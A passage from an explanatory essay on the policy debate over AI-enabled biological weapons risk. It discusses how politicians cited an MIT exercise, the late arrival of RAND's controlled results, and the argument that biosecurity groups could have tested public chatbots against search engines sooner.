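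Meanwhile, politicians were relying on the evidence they had. According to Science|Business, two US senators cited the MIT exercise when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, to look into the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons. In the same article, Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists argued that an average person lacked the laboratory skill to use what AI provided. No biosecurity nonprofit had yet published a controlled test that could help readers decide between the senators' concern and Jeffery's argument. RAND's full results appeared seven months after the MIT paper and more than two months after President Biden's executive order.

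An earlier test would probably not have changed the executive order much, since reporting rules and further studies are reasonable even with little evidence. The delay did more harm to the debate over open models. SecureBio's researchers were proposing a liability law, and their critics could reply that nobody had tried the same task with a search engine.

Dividing the work made sense for unreleased models, because only the companies could give outsiders access to them. It is harder to justify for public chatbots, since a biosecurity group could have run a small comparison without a company's help.
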